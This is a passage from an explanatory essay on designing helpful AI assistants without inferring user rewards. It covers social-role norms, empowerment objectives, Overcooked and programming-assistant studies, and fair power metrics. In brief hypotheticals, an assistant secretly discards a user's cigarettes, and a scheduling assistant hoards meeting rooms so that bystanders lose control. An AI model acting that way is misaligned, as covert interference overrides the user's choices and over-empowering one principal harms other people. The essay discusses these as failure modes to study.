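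Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use reward functions only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one thing off against another. For everything else, they propose that an AI system should follow norms that suit its social role, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would try to live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Different systems would have different norms, just as doctors and shopkeepers do.

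This proposal handles Bob's case rather well. A good human assistant wouldn't push cigarettes on him or secretly throw them away, and wouldn't need a theory of his true preferences to know that. But part of being a good assistant is working out what the other person wants, so the machine still needs to infer this using a model of the person. The norms determine how far it should act on what it infers. Negotiating those norms is also a large political task, because people who disagree about whether Bob should smoke may disagree just as much about what a good assistant would do for him.

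### Opening doors without knowing where the person is going

Objectives are hard to infer, but a machine might help without inferring any. It could try to increase a person's *empowerment*, which measures how much their actions affect what happens next. In information theory, this is the mutual information between the person's actions and the later state of the world. Suppose someone stands in a hall with four doors and tries each equally often. If all the doors are locked, they stay in the hall whichever door they try, and their empowerment is zero. A machine can unlock all four without knowing which room the person wants. Their choice then determines which room they enter, and their empowerment is 2 bits.

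Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, found a way to estimate this quantity in larger problems. They also proved the first formal link between empowerment and reward. If E is the person's empowerment, added up over time, and J is the reward they achieve on average, then for a Boltzmann-rational person

$$\sqrt{E} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

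so high empowerment guarantees a certain amount of reward. The theorem assumes that the machine looks far enough ahead, that the person can reach every state of the world, and that they are equally likely to have any objective. The last assumption is the most doubtful. It gives someone who wants a scorpion in the bedroom as much weight as someone who doesn't.

The method was tested in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together in a cramped kitchen. The machine's partner was a program that imitated human players.

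| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferred reward | Earlier empowerment method | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In tests without real people, the new method had the best score in every kitchen. But the machine that inferred a reward did no better, or only slightly better, than random moves in two of the three kitchens, and much worse than random moves in the third. The results are therefore clearer evidence that empowerment can be useful than that it beats a good method of inference.

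*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) includes a study of programming assistants with human participants. The paper starts from the observation that programmers have little influence on the result while typing code that anyone could predict. The researchers trained a language model to write the predictable code and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. For each piece of code in the training data, their method finds the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a high enough probability, and trains the assistant to suggest exactly that.

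Eighteen programmers then tried this assistant and an ordinary one, without knowing which was which. Fourteen (78%) said they preferred the empowering assistant. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. However, its suggestions were also fewer (about 208 per person against 333) and about half as long, so participants may have preferred it because it interrupted them less. The study compared ratings and editing, so it doesn't show whether people wrote better programs. In simulations, where a language model played the programmer, the method raised the share of problems solved, in one case to more than double that of the best alternative.

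The method works without an objective but still requires a model of the person. The language model must predict what a programmer would probably type. If it treats an unusual decision as routine, the assistant will make that decision for the programmer.

### Power is not welfare

Helping one person control the world can reduce someone else's control. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so that the rest of the team can't find one. They built gridworlds in which an assistant moved boxes to empower one user while a bystander went about their own business. In 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment than with a reference assistant that wasn't trying to help the user. A machine that infers the manager's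 objective could make the same mistake, though it might learn that the manager cares about the team.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, want machines to take everyone's power into account, on the grounds that being able to pursue diverse goals is essential for wellbeing. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, draw on Sen's work on people's capabilities and define a person's power I by the goals they could attain:

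$$I = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,2}$$

Here C<sub>g</sub> is the probability that the person would attain goal g if it were their goal, with a discount for delay. A person who can attain any of four goals for certain has 2 bits of power. Squaring the probabilities favours reliability, so four goals with a 50% chance each are worth 0 bits, less than two certain goals are worth. When the machine adds up power across people, it gives extra weight to those who have the least.

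Calculating C<sub>g</sub> requires the same counterfactual models of the person as inverse reinforcement learning, but the machine does not infer which of them describes the actual person. Heitzig and Potham think this may be enough to make a machine both safe and useful, and they leave the empirical tests to a companion paper.

The dieter example shows what gets lost. Suppose the only goals are eating salad and eating cake, and that where cake is available, someone who tries to eat salad succeeds half the time. In the restaurant without dessert, the dieter can attain only the salad goal, with certainty, which gives 0 bits. In the other restaurant, the dieter can attain the cake goal with certainty and the salad goal half the time, which gives log₂(1 + 0.25), or 0.32 bits. The machine would therefore send the dieter to the restaurant with cake.

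Myers and colleagues raise a more serious case themselves. A couple who have a child will have far fewer options for where to go on holiday, and nobody wants a machine that discourages people from having children for that reason. Many of the things people value most, such as marriage, a vocation or a promise, close off other options. A machine could make an exception for a couple who want a child, but then it would have to infer their objective after all. Or it could follow a norm against obstructing such decisions, regardless of how they affect its measure of power.
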